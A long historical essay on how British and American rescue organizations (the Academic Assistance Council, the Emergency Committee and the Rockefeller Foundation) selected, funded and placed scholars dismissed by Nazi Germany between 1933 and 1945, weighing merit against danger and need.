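# How rescue organizations selected, funded and placed scholars displaced by Nazi Germany, 1933–1945, and what AI safety funders can use from it

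## The dismissals and the organizations that responded

Between 1933 and 1945, a few private organizations in Britain and the United States looked for money and posts for scholars whom the Nazi state had driven out of their universities. The Academic Assistance Council (AAC) in London and the Emergency Committee in Aid of Displaced German Scholars in New York both began in May 1933, within weeks of the first dismissals. The Rockefeller Foundation, an American philanthropy that had paid for much European research between the wars, set up its own programme the same year and a second one in 1940. These organizations worked with university teachers and researchers rather than refugees in general, and unusually many records survive about this small group.

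### The Civil Service Law

On 7 April 1933, a little over two months after Hitler became chancellor, his government issued the Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service (the Civil Service Law). German universities were state institutions, so the law covered their staff along with judges and ministry clerks. It opens by allowing officials to be discharged "even when there are no grounds for such action under existing law" (German History in Documents and Images, *Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service*, an English text that originated with the Nuremberg prosecution staff).

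Section 3 of the law required officials of "non-Aryan descent" to retire. Section 4 allowed the authorities to dismiss anyone whose earlier political activity cast doubt on their loyalty to the national state. Section 6 also allowed them to retire people merely to simplify administration, provided the post was left unfilled. Those affected could not appeal, and the authorities had to notify them by 30 September 1933. Section 8 denied a pension to anyone removed for descent or politics with less than ten years' service.

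An ordinance of 11 April, not the law itself, defined "non-Aryan". One "non-Aryan" parent or grandparent was enough, according to the University of Bern's *First Ordinance to Implement the Law*. The definition included Christians and people with no religion, so historians of the dismissals tend to write of academics "of Jewish origin".

Section 3 exempted officials already in service on 1 August 1914, those who had fought at the front for Germany or its allies in the World War, and those who had lost a father or a son in it. The interior minister could make further exceptions for officials abroad. The three exemptions favoured older men. A scholar born in 1903 had been too young to fight and could qualify only if his father had been killed in the war. He was also less likely to have ten years of pensionable service.

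The exemptions delayed many dismissals but prevented hardly any. *Persecution and Escape* (Becker, Lindenthal and colleagues, 2024) traced the careers of 1,327 dismissed academics of Jewish origin and found that 77 percent lost their posts in 1933 or 1934. The other three hundred or so stayed on longer. The government revoked the exemptions after the Nuremberg racial laws of September 1935, and by 1939 virtually no academic of Jewish origin still had a post. Even the physiologist Otto Meyerhof, a Nobel laureate, kept his post at his Kaiser Wilhelm Institute only until 1938.

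Protest from inside the German establishment achieved nothing. Max Planck, the physicist who presided over the Kaiser Wilhelm Society, asked Hitler in person to stop dismissing scientists. *Science in Exile* (Brinson, 2006) retells Planck's later account of the meeting, in which Hitler claimed that his quarrel was with Communists and not with Jews, then added that every Jew was a Communist. He became so furious that Planck had to break off the conversation.

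Germany annexed Austria in March 1938, and dismissals followed there. By the summer of 1939 the London register of displaced scholars listed 463 names from Austria and 107 from Czechoslovakia. It also listed 194 from Italy, whose Fascist government had passed its own racial laws, and 78 from Spain. During the war, academics in Poland, France and the other occupied countries faced the same persecution.

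Leaving Germany was legal for most of this period. Becker and colleagues note that the regime did not formally restrict emigration in the 1930s, though it used the Reich Flight Tax to confiscate the assets of Jews who left or seemed about to. In October 1940 it deported 7,000 Jews from southern Germany to camps in southern France, from which some could still get out. By October 1941 it no longer let Jews emigrate at all, and systematic deportation to the death camps began. Any rescue of a scholar from Germany itself had to happen in the eight and a half years before then.

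### Who lost their posts

German academic ranks had no exact English or American equivalents. A full professor, the highest rank, held a salaried chair, normally for life, and usually directed its institute or seminar. To become eligible for a chair, a scholar wrote a second thesis after the doctorate and received a licence to teach. Someone with the licence but without a salaried chair was a Privatdozent, who lived on students' lecture fees, family money or another job, sometimes for many years. An assistant had a paid post in a professor's institute, usually for a fixed term, and many Privatdozenten worked as assistants for the income.

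A dismissed professor lost a salary and a laboratory or library, while a Privatdozent lost the teaching licence that was often their only formal tie to a university. Rank still mattered abroad. American immigration law admitted a "professor" outside its national quotas but did not mention Privatdozenten or assistants.

Becker and colleagues put the total loss at around 20 percent of all German academics by 1939. They also compiled a roster of 1,370 dismissed academics with at least one Jewish grandparent, using a printed list of displaced scholars and 76 studies of individual universities and subjects. The average age of those on the roster was 44 in 1933. Of the group, 78 percent were married and only 4 percent were women. Most knew a foreign language, but just 6 percent had worked abroad before 1933, so few could ask a former employer in another country to take them back.

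People at the time used other numbers, mostly because they were counting different groups. The League of Nations' High Commissioner for refugees from Germany reported 1,202 dismissed Jewish professors and scientists, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Reveal Exiles Assisted by Rockefeller*. The printed list published in London in 1936 contained 1,639 names, Jewish and non-Jewish, from 60 disciplines. The London register of 1939 had 1,370 entries from Germany, the same figure as the modern roster. The match is a coincidence, because the register lists the people on an organization's books at one date, while the roster is a reconstruction of everybody of Jewish origin who lost a post.

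Sources disagree on how many scholars were dismissed for their descent and how many for their politics. Michael Cox, in an account for the London School of Economics (LSE), writes that about 15 percent of university teachers were out by the autumn of 1933, most of them for political beliefs and a third because they were Jewish. Brinson estimates that around 90 percent of the exiled academics lost their posts on racial grounds. Cox is describing the first months and Brinson the exiles as a whole, but that difference is hardly enough to explain so wide a gap. The lists fit Brinson's figure better. One has 1,370 people of Jewish origin and the other has 1,639 names of every kind, which puts the Jewish share above four-fifths, even allowing for the lists' imperfect overlap.

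Medicine was the largest field, with nearly a third of the first 1,200 scholars by Cox's figures. More than 300 came from law and the social sciences.

### The job market they entered

The dismissed scholars were looking for work in the middle of the Depression. More than 2,000 American professors, almost a tenth of the profession, lost their jobs between 1930 and 1933, Epstein reports in *Book Review*, drawing on *Well Worth Saving*, Laurel Leff's history of American universities and the refugees. Universities cut budgets and salaries and stopped hiring. So there were more unemployed professors in the United States alone than dismissed scholars on the High Commissioner's list, and a university president who gave a post to a German could expect complaints from Americans.

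Jobs were also scarce in Britain, where universities had recently reduced staff, cut pay and delayed promotions. The physicist Rudolf Peierls, himself a refugee, remembered them as "static", with hardly a vacancy unless somebody resigned, retired or died. On 12 April 1933, five days after the Civil Service Law, the British cabinet discussed the expulsions. It was interested in bringing prominent Jewish scientists, doctors and artists to the country, partly for their knowledge and partly for the good impression it would make. It also thought that taxpayers should not have to support any refugee, however eminent.

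The rescuers therefore had to provide funding for the scholars they placed and avoid appearing to take jobs from native academics. Antisemitism made both harder in Britain and America.

### The Academic Assistance Council

The British organization, the AAC, began in a Vienna hotel in the spring of 1933. William Beveridge, director of the LSE, was in the city with the economist Lionel Robbins, working on a Rockefeller-funded study of prices. By Beveridge's later account, the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises came in with a newspaper listing professors whom the Nazis were dismissing. Beveridge went home and set up a fund at the LSE to which staff gave a share of their salaries. He then recruited allies outside the LSE, most importantly the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who became the AAC's first president.

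It is uncertain how much of the idea was Beveridge's own. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who had left Berlin after the Nazi takeover, met Beveridge in Vienna and seems to have pressed him to create a committee in England. Beveridge's 1959 memoir does not mention Szilard. In Cox's reading, Szilard supplied the urgency and Beveridge the connections. This seems fair, since Szilard admitted to Beveridge that he lacked "a knowledge of the English way of doing things".

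On 22 May 1933 the new council issued a founding statement with 41 signatories, among them John Maynard Keynes and the poet A. E. Housman. *The Times* carried it two days later, and the council first met on 1 June. Its stated purpose, as quoted in *22 May 1933* (2023) by Cara (the Council for At-Risk Academics, as the AAC is now called), was "the relief of suffering and the defence of learning and science". Beveridge would have liked to attack the German government, but others thought it wiser not to, and the statement disclaimed any "unfriendly feelings to the people of any country". It also insisted that the issue was not a Jewish one alone, because the founders feared that saying otherwise would stir up latent antisemitism in British public life.

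Between May and August 1933 the AAC raised nearly £10,000, most of it from British academics, according to Cara's *Our History*. It paid scholars directly, with small maintenance grants meant to keep them in academic work until they found a proper post. A laboratory could therefore offer bench space to someone it could not afford to employ. The council was also what Brinson calls a kind of specialised employment exchange between refugees and universities. Walter Adams, a young history lecturer, ran the office as general secretary, and Esther Simpson, whom Szilard had recruited, was assistant secretary.

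The AAC's founders expected to need it only briefly. In 1936 Rutherford wrote in *Science* that "the devastation of the German universities still continues" and that the work required a permanent body, and the AAC became the Society for the Protection of Science and Learning (SPSL). Adams was still using AAC paper that December, for a letter in the University at Albany's *Society for the Protection of Science and Learning* file.

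### The Emergency Committee

The effort in New York began in May 1933, when Alfred E. Cohn, Bernard Flexner and Fred M. Stein, who belonged to a small circle of academics and philanthropists, approached Stephen Duggan. Duggan directed the Institute of International Education, which promoted student and academic exchange and already had a list of displaced Germans. The four organized the Emergency Committee (a different body from the Emergency Rescue Committee of 1940). Livingston Farrand, president of Cornell University, chaired it, and Duggan, as secretary, in effect ran it. His assistant was Edward R. Murrow, who later became a famous broadcaster.

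On 27 May the organizers wrote to American university presidents, offering the committee's help in appointing displaced Germans to "honorary chairs" for two or three years, entirely on outside money (Malherek 2019, *Walter Kotschnig and the German Refugee Scholar Crisis*). The arrangement was a response to the Depression. A university got a distinguished scholar at no cost, and unemployed Americans could not complain that he had taken a place in the regular budget. Like their London colleagues, the organizers thought the German crisis would probably pass, so two or three years did not seem as short to them as it does in hindsight.

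The committee got its money mainly from foundations, with some from individuals. According to the New York Public Library's *Emergency Committee in Aid of Displaced Foreign Scholars records*, it made grants to colleges, universities and other institutions, which then employed the scholars, rather than to the scholars themselves. It later added fellowships, chiefly for artists and writers. A scholar without an interested institution could therefore expect little help from the New York committee, whereas the AAC could at least give him money to live on. In 1938 the committee extended its remit beyond Germany and changed "German" in its name to "Foreign". It disbanded in 1945.

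### The Rockefeller programmes

The Rockefeller Foundation had more money than either committee but a narrower purpose for it. After its experience in the First World War, it had decided against large-scale relief, so the programme it started in 1933, the Special Research Aid Fund for Deposed Scholars, was a research fund. It gave money to European and American universities and research institutes that took on scholars dismissed for their religion or politics, and it typically covered half the salary. It helped mainly Germans and ran until 1939, with some further grants up to 1945.

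The German advance in the west prompted the second programme. On 3 June 1940, with France collapsing, the foundation's director for the social sciences, Joseph Willits, sent his colleagues a memorandum titled "If Hitler Wins". The Rockefeller Archive Center's *The Rockefeller Foundation's Refugee Scholar Program* quotes from it. Willits wanted the foundation to move the best scholars out of the overrun countries and Britain, and to "shop for the best" with American universities' needs in mind. He said he would do this cold-bloodedly.

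Thomas Appleget, a vice-president, objected on 9 July. He argued that applications would swamp the foundation, that rejected applicants would resent it, and that its officers would confuse "the hardboiled desire to save intellect and the humanitarian desire to save lives". He proposed that the foundation instead give $100,000 to the Institute of International Education and take no part in choosing the scholars. Two days later, after talking to people inside and outside the foundation, he changed his mind. He wrote that no other organization was so well equipped to select the scholars and that any delegation would be "simply a meaningless smoke screen". The Emergency Program for European Scholars followed, with funds for one hundred people.

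Appleget's first memorandum was right about the confusion. In May 1942 Willits wanted to end the programme because the longer it ran, the more it resembled relief.

### Other bodies and a timeline

Several smaller organizations also helped. In 1933 the pathologist Philipp Schwartz founded the refugees' own organization, the Notgemeinschaft Deutscher Wissenschaftler im Ausland (Emergency Association of German Scientists Abroad), in Zurich. The SPSL absorbed its staff and archives around 1936. Alvin Johnson, director of the New School for Social Research in New York, hired a faculty of exiles, fourteen at first, and opened it in October 1933 as the "University in Exile". Separate committees served individual professions, such as medicine. The American Academy for Jewish Research ran a fellowship scheme for Jewish studies, which King describes in *The Refugee Research Fellowship Program, 1933-1945*.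 British Jews, who had promised to cover the costs of the refugees' arrival, had a Jewish Academic Committee that gave its own grants.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April 1933 | German government issues the Civil Service Law |
| 11 April 1933 | Ordinance: one "non-Aryan" grandparent is enough |
| 22 May 1933 | AAC publishes its founding statement in London |
| 27 May 1933 | Emergency Committee's organizers write to American university presidents |
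| 1933 | Rockefeller Foundation starts the Special Research Aid Fund |
| 30 September 1933 | Deadline for notices under the Civil Service Law |
| October 1933 | University in Exile opens at the New School |
| September 1935 | Nuremberg racial laws; the exemptions end afterwards |
| 1936 | AAC becomes the SPSL; the printed list of displaced scholars appears |
| March 1938 | Germany annexes Austria |
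| 1938 | Emergency Committee extends its work to scholars from other countries |
| November 1938 | Kristallnacht, the nationwide pogrom, sends many more people looking for a way out |
| September 1939 | War begins in Europe |
| June 1940 | German troops take Paris; Willits circulates "If Hitler Wins" |
| July 1940 | Appleget drops his objection to a direct Rockefeller programme |
| By October 1941 | Germany bars Jews from emigrating |
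| May 1942 | Willits urges an end to the Emergency Program |
| 1945 | Emergency Committee disbands |

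## Registering applicants and choosing whom to help

Far more people asked the committees for help than the committees could pay for. The Emergency Committee in New York received appeals from some 6,000 displaced scholars and professional people between 1933 and 1945, according to the New York Public Library, which keeps its records. The committee assisted 335 of them, about one in eighteen. In London, the AAC and its successor, the SPSL, opened files on about 2,500 people. The Rockefeller Archive Center counts 303 awards under the Rockefeller Foundation's two programmes. The same person could appear in all three sets of records, so these figures can't be added together.

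### The questionnaire

By the late summer of 1933 the AAC had received hundreds of letters. *Reason for Dismissal? — Jewish Faith* (Loewenau, 2017) uses the society's files on 111 German-speaking neurologists and psychologists to reconstruct how its staff handled these letters. Some applicants had not yet received notice of dismissal. The psychiatrist Alfred Storch was on a nine-month fellowship at a Swiss mental hospital when he wrote on 28 August 1933 to ask whether he could work in an English one.

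Every applicant had to send several professional references, a list of publications and a completed questionnaire. Most of the neuroscientists started collecting these documents months before they applied, and some started years before.

The questionnaire had four pages. On the first, applicants gave their name, age, nationality, specialism and place of work, and listed people who could vouch for their expertise. On the second, they explained why and when they had lost their post, and whether they had a pension, other income or a job offer from abroad. The third covered religion and languages. The AAC wanted to know whether applicants spoke English and had published in it, since someone who could not talk to British colleagues would be hard to place. Applicants also gave their marital status and said whether they had children. Finally, they named the countries they hoped to go to and those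 they would refuse, which could include the tropics, the Far East, the Soviet Union and South Africa.

The staff used the answers about income, job offers and dependants to judge how urgent a case was. In principle this helped younger scholars, because those with less than ten years' service had no pension to declare. The list of referees favoured older scholars, who knew more people.

Most applicants gave their Jewish origin as the reason for their dismissal, and about 12 percent cited their politics. The files cover only one group of disciplines, but the proportion is close to Brinson's estimate for exiled academics as a whole. When asked about destinations, single people were more willing to leave Europe, while men with families tended to refuse the British colonies because they thought the climate too hard for their wives. Up to 95 percent of these applicants were men.

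None of the questions Loewenau lists is about arrest, violence or physical danger. In 1933 the AAC's founders were thinking of people who had lost their jobs and needed new ones.

### Referees and interviews

Walter Adams, a historian, and Esther Simpson, who had studied modern languages, ran the London office. Neither could judge an applicant's research, so they depended on specialists who knew the work. Many refugees thought it helped to have famous referees and contacts in Britain or the United States. An applicant whose work only his own professor knew had few referees to list on the form.

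The Emergency Committee collected more information. Its files contain curricula vitae, colleagues' recommendations, reports of personal interviews, and American academics' assessments of candidates' teaching and personality. Some also hold photographs and reprints of articles. Interviews were easier to arrange with scholars who had already reached New York than with those still in Germany. From 1933 to 1935 the committee had a representative in Europe, Elijah Bagster-Collins, but his main task was to build relations with the AAC and get information from it. The Executive Committee made the final choice. Its members included the founders and representatives of universities, philanthropies and other refugee organizations.

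Specialists considered more than research. At the end of May 1933, four American mathematicians met the committee to discuss about 25 of their German colleagues. They thought Issai Schur was possibly the best mathematician among the candidates but probably too old. Richard Courant was an able administrator, but they feared he would not accept a subordinate post. Edmund Landau had enough money of his own. The committee eventually supported about 25 mathematicians, but not Schur, who went to Palestine.

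### Exchanging names and printing the List

The committees of 1933 at first had too little contact with one another. The SPSL's staff later admitted that, as a result, each committee tended to help refugees inside its own country, even when those refugees could have found a lasting post sooner in another.

The committees pooled their names. James McDonald, the League of Nations' High Commissioner for refugees from Germany, had an Experts Committee that brought the academic committees together. From the spring of 1934, Walter Kotschnig, an Austrian political scientist, worked for McDonald on placing scholars and other professionals. The Emergency Committee helped pay for his post. Kotschnig worked with the AAC to keep lists of dismissed scholars up to date and sent them to the committees. Malherek reports that Kotschnig thought only about half of some 1,200 scholars were worth placing, and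 that the committees' officers generally agreed. The people who kept the lists had therefore privately ruled out about 600 scholars before any university had reviewed the names.

McDonald resigned in December 1935 and the Experts Committee ended. Kotschnig stayed on for some months as a go-between, then took a professorship in Massachusetts. The AAC in London still kept details of every displaced scholar it knew of, including those who had not left Germany. The Notgemeinschaft, the refugees' own organization, worked from the same office and kept its own files.

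In autumn 1936 the two London organizations and the Emergency Committee jointly published the *List of Displaced German Scholars* (1936), which has 125 pages in the Kenyon College copy. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for it, and the Notgemeinschaft circulated it confidentially to universities, especially in the United States and South America. A 16-page supplement, reprinted as *Supplementary list of displaced German scholars 1937* (1987), updated the list.

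The SPSL called the List complete. It had 1,639 names, many more than Kotschnig's count of the dismissed, so a university that wanted a chemist could find people in it whom Kotschnig would have left out. Scholars on the List still needed a host, and in most cases a grant, and the committees did apply tests for those.

### What each organization required

On 13 November 1937 Beveridge, the new master of University College, Oxford, chaired a private meeting there of delegates from the committees. The SPSL's staff prepared a memorandum for the meeting that described each organization's rules and is now in the University at Albany's archives. The table draws mainly on this memorandum and adds the Rockefeller rules of 1940.

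| | AAC / SPSL | Emergency Committee | Rockefeller, from 1933 | Rockefeller, from 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who was eligible | University teachers and researchers of any country who could not work there because of race, religion or political opinion | Former holders of a post in a German university; from 1938, other countries too | Scholars who had lost their posts for religious or political reasons | Scholars who had lost their posts and were in some danger |
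| Academic test | Work that justified continuing in research (wording of 1937) | Normally the rank of professor or Privatdozent | Distinguished reputation, or a past Rockefeller fellowship | Outstanding in their field |
| Age | Staff wanted special help for those aged 25 to 35 | Young Americans objected to rivals aged 25 to 35 | Mostly senior; a few younger scholars in 1934 | "Productive years" |
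| First move | The scholar applied | A university asked for a particular scholar | A university or institute asked | The foundation's officers selected |
| Prospects | Temporary place in a British university or institute | University to take over after two years at most | From 1935, host to appoint within a year or two | Teaching post assured for at least two years |

The Emergency Committee's rank requirement worked much like an age limit, because it excluded recent PhDs and assistants who had no licence to teach. In December 1936 John Whyte, who had succeeded Murrow as assistant secretary, wrote that a young Berlin mathematician with a fresh doctorate was not a displaced scholar in the committee's "restricted use of that term". The committee did make exceptions, including one for Hans Fried, a Viennese schoolteacher who had published five papers in good mathematical journals. But in October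 1941 Duggan explained that it had since declined to consider anyone else who had not been a professor or Privatdozent.

The committee's friends urged caution, citing competition with young Americans for jobs. Simon Flexner, a medical scientist who represented the American National Academy of Sciences at Oxford, had consulted his brother Bernard, one of the committee's founders. He told the meeting that younger men in the universities opposed bringing in more Germans. They did not mind distinguished senior scholars but objected to men of 25 to 35 who were not yet "made" and wanted the same jobs. More money would not solve this, he said, because the young Americans would object just as much if the Germans came fully paid for. If he was right, the "honorary chairs" of 1933, which outside donors were to finance, addressed the cost of hiring Germans but not the young Americans' objection.

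The Rockefeller Foundation preferred people it already knew. Its first grants went to senior scholars of high reputation and occasionally to younger men who had held its fellowships. In 1934 it added a few younger scholars on special recommendation. To qualify, a scholar had to have been dismissed. Carl Ludwig Siegel, a leading mathematician, wanted to leave Germany but still had his chair, so his friends had to ask the foundation for money from another budget.

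According to Loewenau, the foundation also expected a candidate to hold a permanent position in a research institution, which few refugees did, and would not consider stateless applicants. This second rule could exclude the many Jewish scientists whom the Nazi government had stripped of their nationality. The foundation relaxed its conditions as the persecution worsened.

The SPSL changed its academic test at the Oxford meeting. Its staff had proposed helping only people who had held university posts, and excluding practising doctors, lawyers and other professionals. The delegates agreed instead to help scholars "who have manifested an activity justifying the continuance by them of scientific work". A gifted researcher without a post could now qualify, but somebody had to judge what the research was worth, which is harder than checking whether the applicant had held a university post.

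The delegates also agreed not to help scholars who had lost their work "for purely economic reasons", which ruled out the many academics whom the Depression had put out of a job. Help had to be free of political bias, and the staff's draft specified that communists, National Socialists, fascists and neutrals should have equal access. Aage Friis, a Danish historian, warned that this would be difficult in practice. Denmark had received fascist "refugees", some of whom turned out to be spies. The committees were to help both Jews and non-Jews, and to show this, their members were not to be mainly Jewish.

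### The Rockefeller debate of 1940

In "If Hitler Wins", written in June 1940, Joseph Willits expected that millions of people would need or want to leave their countries, and he feared that the foundation would come under "terrific" pressure to become a relief body. He therefore wanted to decide at once, at least for the social sciences, which small part of the task the foundation could take on, and he proposed relocating the best scholars. He included Britain, which had not fallen, because he was planning for the possibility that it would.

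Willits gave two purposes, saving European scholars and improving American universities, but argued mostly from the universities' interests. He assumed that these countries would be poor places for a first-class person to stay under Nazi rule, and that the United States could gain from this. Less than two weeks later, after German troops had entered Paris, he pressed his colleagues again.

The officers argued through the summer. On 9 July, Thomas Appleget raised three objections. The most fundamental was that the programme confused saving intellect with saving lives, which would have been a problem even with enough staff and few applicants. The officers would be choosing scholars for their intellect while knowing that the choice might also decide who lived. His solution was to give the money to the Institute of International Education and let it choose.

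Two days later he took this back, seeing no way for the foundation to "escape responsibility" for deciding whom to help. If an institute spent Rockefeller money on a list that everyone would attribute to Rockefeller, the arrangement would only hide who was choosing. He claimed that no other organization was so well equipped to choose, which was fair, since the foundation had financed European research for years and its officers knew many of the candidates.

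These are good reasons against delegating the choice. They do not touch his worry about mixing up intellect and lives, and in the passages that the Rockefeller Archive Center quotes he did not come back to it. The foundation went ahead with a programme for one hundred scholars, and to be accepted a scholar had to:

1. be outstanding in their field;
2. be in their productive years;
3. have lost their position and be generally considered in some danger, for religious, racial or political reasons;
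4. hold the promise of improving scholarship in American universities;
5. have an assurance of a teaching position for at least two years.

The fifth condition came from American visa law, but it also protected the foundation's budget, because a scholar without a long-term post would soon have needed more money.

Only the third criterion concerned the danger to the scholar, and any danger was enough to meet it. When an officer compared two endangered economists, the rules did not favour the one whom the Gestapo was more likely to arrest. The other four criteria favoured the abler, younger or more employable of the two.

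### For and against choosing by merit

SPSL staff pointed out at Oxford in 1937 that keeping a scholar in research cost far more than relief. Scholars who were to remain university teachers had to keep working while they looked for a post, so they needed larger grants, for longer, than any relief agency could justify. The staff saw no hope of raising such sums from the charitable public and looked to foundations and a few rich donors. A committee that took these funders' money for scholarship and then chose by need alone would have struggled to explain why one historian should get a year's grant that could have fed several families.

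That argument supports having a separate fund for scholars much more than it supports ranking them by eminence, and the SPSL's own experience counted against ranking. In the same memorandum, the staff admitted that the committees had given money to "extremely distinguished scholars" who would have found new positions without it. If the purpose was to preserve learning on a small budget, those grants had achieved little, since the most famous refugees often needed a committee least. The staff also admitted the opposite mistake of helping "scientifically unimportant persons" who had not been obliged to leave Germany. The delegates thought the remarks about uneconomical spending were misleading and inaccurate, and agreed that they should not appear in that form in any public statement.

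A better argument for choosing on merit was that a committee could not make a university want the scholars it funded. The Emergency Committee accepted this and waited for universities to ask for scholars. Some universities did not want even free professors unless they had picked them. Carl Friedrich, who taught government at Harvard, told The Harvard Crimson, in *Harvard Preferred Hiring Its Own Faculty*, that the university paid its refugees' salaries itself because it valued control over its faculty more than the free services of men it might not want.

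But universities that chose for themselves also used criteria unrelated to scholarship. *Well Worth Saving* (Leff, 2020) lists age, politics, gender and money among the grounds on which American universities decided whom to hire. The physicist Arthur von Hippel joined the Massachusetts Institute of Technology after a businessman, Carl Boschwitz, had put up $1,500 of von Hippel's $3,000 salary. A university's willingness to hire depended partly on who was paying, so a committee with money could change it.

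The committees also had to keep the public, and especially native academics, on their side. Eminence helped, as Simon Flexner's remark about distinguished senior men suggests. But the SPSL's staff thought the 1933 appeals had succeeded because the dramatic dismissal of hundreds of teachers startled the public, and they expected to raise less once the shock had worn off. Flexner suggested that a new wave of persecution might bring American sentiment round. Sympathy for the victims could thus raise money from donors who were not moved by admiration for their publications, although it tended to fade between outrages.

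The main objection to choosing by merit was that the committees judged merit by reputation, which takes time to build. The SPSL's staff argued that scholars aged 25 to 35 were doing their most creative work and writing their first major publication, but were hardly known outside their own university. Even a year or two's interruption could damage their development for good. Unlike older colleagues, they had no savings or unpublished work to rely on while they waited. If a university abroad gave one of them a post straight away, young local rivals would resent it unless the newcomer had already proved to be better. The staff thought these scholars needed a period of paid work abroad so that specialists could get to know them. After four years they considered help for this group "the most profitable and the best merited investment" that the committees had made. The academic committees had made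 much the same argument in an earlier pamphlet, which the Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported in *The Daily News Letter*, and Friedrich, too, worried most about the younger men.

Flexner gave the American reply, which was that native scholars were competing for their first posts in these same years, so young refugees were the most politically difficult to help. The SPSL in London and the Emergency Committee in New York may both have been right about their own conditions. The SPSL could pay a young scholar a living allowance without giving him anyone else's job, whereas the Emergency Committee could act only through an appointment.

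Older scholars did not necessarily gain from this. Loewenau found that younger neuroscientists' applications went through faster, while older scholars faced serious problems and delays. She describes ageism in the scientific establishment as quite prevalent. Max Schacherl, a Viennese neurologist born in 1876, applied in 1938, and the SPSL at first turned him down because Britain was restricting the number of Austrians. He paid his own way to London but could not find paid work there. American universities wanted people who were "not too old and not too young", according to the publisher's summary of Leff's book, so a scholar had only a few years of being both well enough known and the right age.

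Selecting by reputation also disadvantaged scholars who had been kept from earning one. Few of the dismissed academics were women, and a test based on rank carried over whatever had kept other women out of the higher posts. The mathematician Hilda Geiringer, who had reached the United States in 1939, wrote to the SPSL in 1947 that women found it much harder than men to attain positions of distinction there. She had officially taken two years off her age to improve her chances. Rules that preferred senior scholars also put a Jewish Privatdozent at a second disadvantage if a German faculty had passed him over for a chair in the 1920s. Years of enforced idleness hurt scholars' chances too. By 1937 the SPSL's staff thought that many Russian and Italian exiles had been away from research too long to be placed in a university again.

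The committees could fairly answer that they had nothing better to go by. Ranking by need would not have solved their problem, since nearly every applicant had lost a livelihood and many were desperate. Other selectors did use different criteria. A Harvard committee that brought over refugee students, not scholars, weighed academic quality, personality, need and danger, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Refugee Scholars to Be Picked*. The American Academy for Jewish Research ranked candidates by age, marital status and health, because its leaders believed that young, healthy and unmarried scholars were the most likely to get American visas. This was efficient, but it put people with families last. The academy chose five of the nineteen candidates with the best prospects, as AAJR's *Challenges of the American Visa System* recounts.

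The evidence from London suggests that merit worked tolerably well as a minimum standard but badly for ranking those who met it. The committees could identify people who had done serious research, but giving priority to the best known among them meant spending scarce money on the candidates with the most alternatives.

### When refusal could mean death

At Oxford in November 1937, the SPSL's staff still feared that the committees might help too many people to leave. They thought the disorderly emigration of 1933 and 1934 had diverted effort from finding permanent posts, and that discouraging it more strongly would probably have been better. They advised committees to take "the strictest possible care" not to create refugees by helping anyone to emigrate before it was essential.

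This made sense as a way to manage a shortage of jobs, but it assumed that dismissed scholars could wait in Germany in reasonable safety. The delegates had reason to doubt that even then, a year before Kristallnacht. Adams reported over 150 recent dismissals of scholars with "non-Aryan" wives, and thought the government might cancel the pensions many dismissed scholars lived on. Friis said that scholars who had come to Denmark to look for openings could not go home, because German officials told them they would be sent to a retraining camp.

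After the annexation of Austria in March 1938, the number of applicants rose again while the SPSL's finances worsened. Loewenau writes that financial strain had pushed the society to favour the most urgent cases. The British government, however, wanted to admit the best in each field, and the most endangered applicants were not always the best. On 25 November 1938, two weeks after the pogrom, Simpson warned the Viennese neurologist Ernst Sträussler that conditions were "very difficult indeed" and advised him to write immediately to anyone he knew in the United States.

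The Rockefeller officers ran into the same conflict under the rules of 1940. In October of that year Earl Hamilton, an economic historian at Duke University, wrote to Willits on behalf of the French historian Marc Bloch. He first made the kind of argument the foundation had asked for, that Bloch would raise the level of economic and social history in America. He then wrote that Bloch was in a precarious position in France and that helping him would be "an act of charity and brotherly love". The foundation invited Bloch to join the programme that month. Bloch would have qualified on scholarship alone, but with less famous candidates the foundation had to decide how much weight to give to their danger. The Rockefeller Archive Center acknowledges that the criteria became harder to follow once it was clear that people who could not leave might not survive.

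Critics have called the programme too limited and elitist, and have said that the foundation could have spent more on it. The Rockefeller Archive Center answers that American immigration quotas prevented the foundation from bringing over more scholars, and that after the First World War it had decided against large-scale relief. The quotas explain less than this suggests, because the programme relied on the State Department for non-quota visas, which were exempt. The foundation had decided against large-scale relief, but that is the policy the critics object to. Getting people out of Europe was extremely hard for other reasons, and only 52 of the programme's scholars reached America. Still, the foundation had set the number at one hundred before it knew how many it could bring.

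On 11 May 1942 Willits wrote to his colleague Roger Evans that the foundation had never intended the programme as relief. He admitted that relief considerations had "undoubtedly had some weight in particular instances", which means that at least a few officers had bent the criteria for someone in danger. Because the programme was turning into relief anyway, he wanted to close it as quickly as its original objective and the goodwill at stake allowed. In June 1940 he had likewise proposed choosing only the best scholars to keep the foundation out of relief work. When he wrote to Evans, Germany was deporting Jews to the death camps, and its ban on their emigration had been in force for more than six months.

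## Raising money and setting the terms of grants

A scholar who passed a committee's tests still needed someone to pay a salary. The AAC in London relied mainly on subscriptions, the Emergency Committee in New York on foundations, and the Rockefeller Foundation on its own endowment. Each organization's source of money strongly affected how long it could promise to support a scholar.

### Subscriptions in Britain

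The AAC's first appeal raised nearly £10,000 by August 1933, but donations then slowed. Subscriptions stood at £13,223 when the council published its first annual report in May 1934, according to *Refugee Professors*, a New Zealand newspaper's summary of the report, archived on Papers Past. About three-quarters of the year's income had therefore arrived in roughly the first three months, while the dismissals were still in the news.

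The Central British Fund for German Jewry gave £2,500, one of the larger gifts. If the AAC counted it among the first year's subscriptions, it made up almost a fifth of them. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported that the money was for both Jewish and non-Jewish scholars, which suited the council because it did not want the public to see its work as a Jewish cause. Some founders and council members also gave particular scholars places or their own money.

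Between 1933 and 1939 the AAC and its successor, the SPSL, raised £100,000 from donors and universities, about £4 million in 2023 money, by Cara's estimate. Later years therefore brought in somewhat more than the first, at £16,000 or £17,000 on average. Cara counts 1,500 to 2,000 academics helped in this period, so an equal split would have given each only £50 to £67. Most of them must have received advice, introductions or a place that someone else paid for.

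### Foundations in America

The banker Felix Warburg and Alan Gregg, a Rockefeller officer, advised the Emergency Committee's organizers and helped them win support from other philanthropic organizations, according to the New York Public Library.

In 1933, 125 members of the Columbia faculty gave almost $4,000 for temporary fellowships, according to Literary Hub's *The American Universities That Took in Scholars from Nazi Europe*. The average gift was about $32, and the total would have paid one established scholar for roughly a year.

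Physicians had their own committee, founded in November 1933. The New York Foundation, where Warburg was a trustee, gave it $92,500 in all, according to the New York Public Library's *New York Foundation Records*.

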